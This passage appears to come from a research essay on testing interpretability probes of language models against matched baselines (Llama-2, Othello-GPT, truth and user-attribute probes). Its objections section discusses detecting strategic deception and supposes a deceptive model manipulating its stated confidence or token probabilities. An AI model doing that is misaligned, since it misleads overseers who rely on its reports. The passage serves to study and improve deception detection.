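| Llama-2 represents where places are, worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 70% to 77% |
| The same, for the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 63% to 75% |
| The same, for New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | At most 4% |
| Othello-GPT represents squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | None |
| Othello-GPT represents squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
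| Llama-2 represents truth (trained on number comparisons, tested on translations) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Llama-2-Chat represents a user's age, gender, education and status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Too little headroom to say |

The claim about places holds for the world and the United States but not for New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number. The claim about truth holds when the probe has to transfer to a new topic. Probes trained and tested on the number comparisons provide little evidence for it, because wording alone predicts those labels with 97% to 99% accuracy.

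The claim about users was weakened most. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text revealed the attribute. A classifier given only the text predicted it about as well as the probes did. Garg points out that the model may still have a picture of its user, but these conversations can't show that it does.

The shares are approximate. Nobody can calculate how well a place's name determines its location, so Garg set the ceiling for the language models to 1, which makes the shares too low. A better text classifier would raise the floor, which would lower the shares. The shares also depend on which simple inputs the floor uses. A nonlinear probe for black and white discs recovered 72% of the headroom above a floor based only on the square and the move number, but 45% above the floor based on who had placed each disc. Garg recommends choosing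 the inputs before looking at the probe's score and reporting several floors when no choice is obviously right.

Recalibrating the baseline tests whether the model's outputs already convey what the probe found, while a floor, such as a classifier that counts short word sequences, tests whether simple features of the input are enough to find it. In *Represented but misread*, probes separated AI-written from human texts well, while the models' answers often ranked the two kinds of text in reverse, so no threshold could have closed the gap. But classifiers that counted short word sequences also separated the texts well, so although the probes beat the outputs by a wide margin, this doesn't show that the model had worked out anything difficult.

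The logic experiment allows both comparisons. Villuri and colleagues found that the number of words each conclusion shared with its premises predicted validity with an AUROC of 0.759. The probe's 0.964 closes 85% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1, and the answer margin's 0.887 closes 53%. The activations therefore contained more than word overlap, and much of that additional information had reached the logits. Garg didn't test the models' outputs, so the truth probes that did so well against the wording baseline might still do no better than a model's probability of answering "yes".

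### Objections to matched baselines

Labels may not exist for the behaviour that matters most, such as strategic deception. But a supervised probe needs labels too, and experimenters can fit the baseline on the same cases they used to train the probe, such as lies the model told on request. They should then leave both unchanged when testing on real cases. If the probe was trained without labels, the baseline should get a correction that doesn't need labels either, such as a threshold at the median margin when the share of yes answers is known. Experimenters can also set a false-alarm threshold using only harmless cases, which are easier to collect. Sometimes they can construct the labels, as Mishra, Sharma and Kumar did by measuring the model's behaviour on problems with provable answers.

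Many commercial APIs hide both token probabilities and activations, so the probe comparison has to run on an open model, where the logits are available. Shi and colleagues ran their activation-based methods on Qwen 3.5 9B, and for Claude Sonnet and Gemini they used stated confidence and agreement among five sampled answers. The second step should therefore report two baselines, one with token probabilities and one with text alone. If the probe beats only the text baseline, its advantage depends on the provider hiding token probabilities. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for those probabilities when a model is confident, because it can hardly distinguish a yes-probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999. Twenty sampled verdicts will all be YES 82% of the time in the first case and 98% of the time in the second.

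A deceptive model might manipulate its stated confidence, and perhaps its token probabilities. That could make a probe more reliable than the outputs, but the experiment still needs the output baseline to show whether it is. The frozen test in the seventh step matters most here, and it should include both models trained to deceive and models instructed to. The baselines should include a different model that reads the transcript, since the tested model's own scores may be worthless.

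Gulati and Wunder note that correctness labels can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's belief, because the two usually agree. A test set for lie detection should therefore include honest mistakes, where the model says something false that it believes.

The last objection is that a fine-tuned baseline is no longer the same model, which is right if the claim is about what the original model represents. In *Represented but misread*, adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its ranking of chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little. The fine-tuned model's answers mostly reflected how the new labels had taught it to use information it already had.

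The fine-tuned baseline is a fair test of the claim that a probe is the better detector, because a developer with labels and access to the weights could use either. The report should give it a separate column beside the baselines from the unchanged model. In the version Shi and colleagues used, the original model writes the answers, and a copy with a small set of added weights only estimates whether they are right. A developer without access to the weights can still train a classifier on the original model's output scores without changing the model.
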